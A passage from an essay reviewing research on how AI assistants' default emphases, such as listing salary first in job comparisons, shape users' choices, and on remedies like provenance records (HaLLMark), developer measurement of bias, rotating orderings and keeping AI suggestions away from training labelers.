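In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants judge listings with two evaluations from a single AI, one based on the photographs and the other on the written specifications, so they can see when the two conflict. These conflicts show people which cases need a closer look, which a general warning can't do.

Getting several answers gives people more to read, and some will take whichever comes first. It also helps only if the answers don't all share the same default. Leading models often share mistakes, and three chatbots could recommend three different jobs in tables that all start with salary. Asking one chatbot for a comparison organised around something other than pay may be more useful than asking three chatbots the same question. But a user has to suspect that the answers favour pay before she can think of asking for that.

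### Keeping a record of what came from the AI

Unlike these methods, a written record might help someone who has already forgotten that an idea came from an AI. HaLLMark is a writing tool that stores a writer's prompts, highlights the AI's text and shows on a timeline when the writer relied on the AI. In *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023), 13 creative writers tried the tool, and it helped them keep a sense of control and ownership. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) reports that it also encouraged them to evaluate the AI's help from the start of writing.

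People can feel in control without remembering a source correctly. Zindulka and colleagues note that HaLLMark's designers justified it on grounds of accountability, ownership and publishers' policies, not memory. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who use such a record name their sources more accurately a week later, or whether using it changes their choices.

Highlighting text would also miss the case in which memory was worst, when a writer puts an AI-assisted idea into her own words. HaLLMark would show that sentence as the writer's own. She might be able to trace the idea through the stored prompts, but only if she went back and read them. Zindulka and colleagues describe another tool, IdeationWeb, that marks ideas instead of text, with one colour for the user's and another for the AI's.

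Even a complete record can't show what someone learned from the order of a table. But if the AI's figures turned out to be wrong, she could search the record for the decisions that used them. The drawback is that somebody has to store a detailed account of how she writes and decides, which she may not want an employer or a software company to have.

### What developers can do

Users' precautions mostly affect how strongly an answer influences them or what happens afterwards. Developers can also change which way the answers lean. Jakesch and colleagues argued in 2023 that the opinions built into language models need monitoring and more careful engineering.

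Developers would first have to measure the lean in ordinary advice, not just in the opinions a model states. Suppose a developer asks its model for 400 job comparisons, worded in many different ways, and salary comes first in 280 of them, or 70%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) ≈ 0.045

so the true rate is probably between 65.5% and 74.5%. This is a cheap test, and it can detect a pattern that no single user could see. The developer would need to repeat it after each update, and to count what the tables omit as well as what they put first.

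A developer could then publish the result or have the chatbot mention it. Pradhan and colleagues found that models seldom disclose their own views. Disclosure is a kind of warning, so it might fail as the autocomplete warnings did. But a notice that the assistant usually lists pay first is more specific than a notice that it may be biased, and it gives users an idea of how to respond. Researchers could test whether the added detail helps.

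Developers can also keep a model's suggestions away from the people whose judgements they use to train or test it. This would stop the suggestions from directly shaping those judgements and help prevent the lean from returning in later models. In the veterinary study, Fogliato and colleagues decided which diagnoses were correct using labels from 10 to 13 radiologists who had examined each X-ray independently. Mars, however, was using the AI tool at the time to help radiologists label new images for training.

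Paying a dozen experts to label every image is expensive. It would be cheaper to have people label a random tenth of the images without AI suggestions and compare those labels with the rest. A large difference would show that the suggestions were changing people's labels, but not whether the labels were getting better or worse. People who work without suggestions may also have absorbed defaults from earlier AI use, and neither this check nor filtering the training data can solve that problem.

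These measures depend on developers choosing, or being required, to take them. Allan and colleagues call it "simply naive" to believe that every AI system will include safeguards against bias, so users will need some protection of their own.

### No answer is free of emphasis

A more basic objection is that developers have no neutral answer to aim at. Bhat and colleagues write that any assistant "must still choose which framings, examples, or arguments to present". If salary isn't in the top row of a table, something else will be, and that could become the default instead.

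Any table comparing job offers has to put something first, but the resulting emphasis can vary in strength and in how many people it affects. A developer can measure how often each criterion comes first and compare that with what people put first when they work alone. It can also vary the order. If salary came first in 70% of tables, rotating five criteria equally through the top row would reduce that to 20%. Each user would still be influenced by whatever she read first, but this would vary between users and from day to day, so no single order would be likely to become a habit. The drawback is that some orders are less useful than others, and a table that began with office parking would annoy most people.

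An experiment described by the University of Chicago shows that changing what an AI assistant emphasises can change people's decisions. Participants used AI writing suggestions while evaluating two employees, John and Jennifer. They offered Jennifer a significantly lower salary when the suggestions stressed stereotypical qualities such as warmth, but also when the suggestions were neutral, so neutral suggestions don't guarantee a fair result. The gap largely disappeared when the suggestions stressed Jennifer's analytical ability and confidence.

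The change worked through the words people used as they wrote, not by making them more aware of stereotypes. It therefore still influenced people without their noticing, but toward a result that the researchers considered fairer. A developer that does this in a product is choosing which way to influence its users, and those who disagree can object only if they know about it. When a question depends on personal priorities, the chatbot could instead ask the user which criteria matter to her, and in what order, before it draws the table, and then follow that order.
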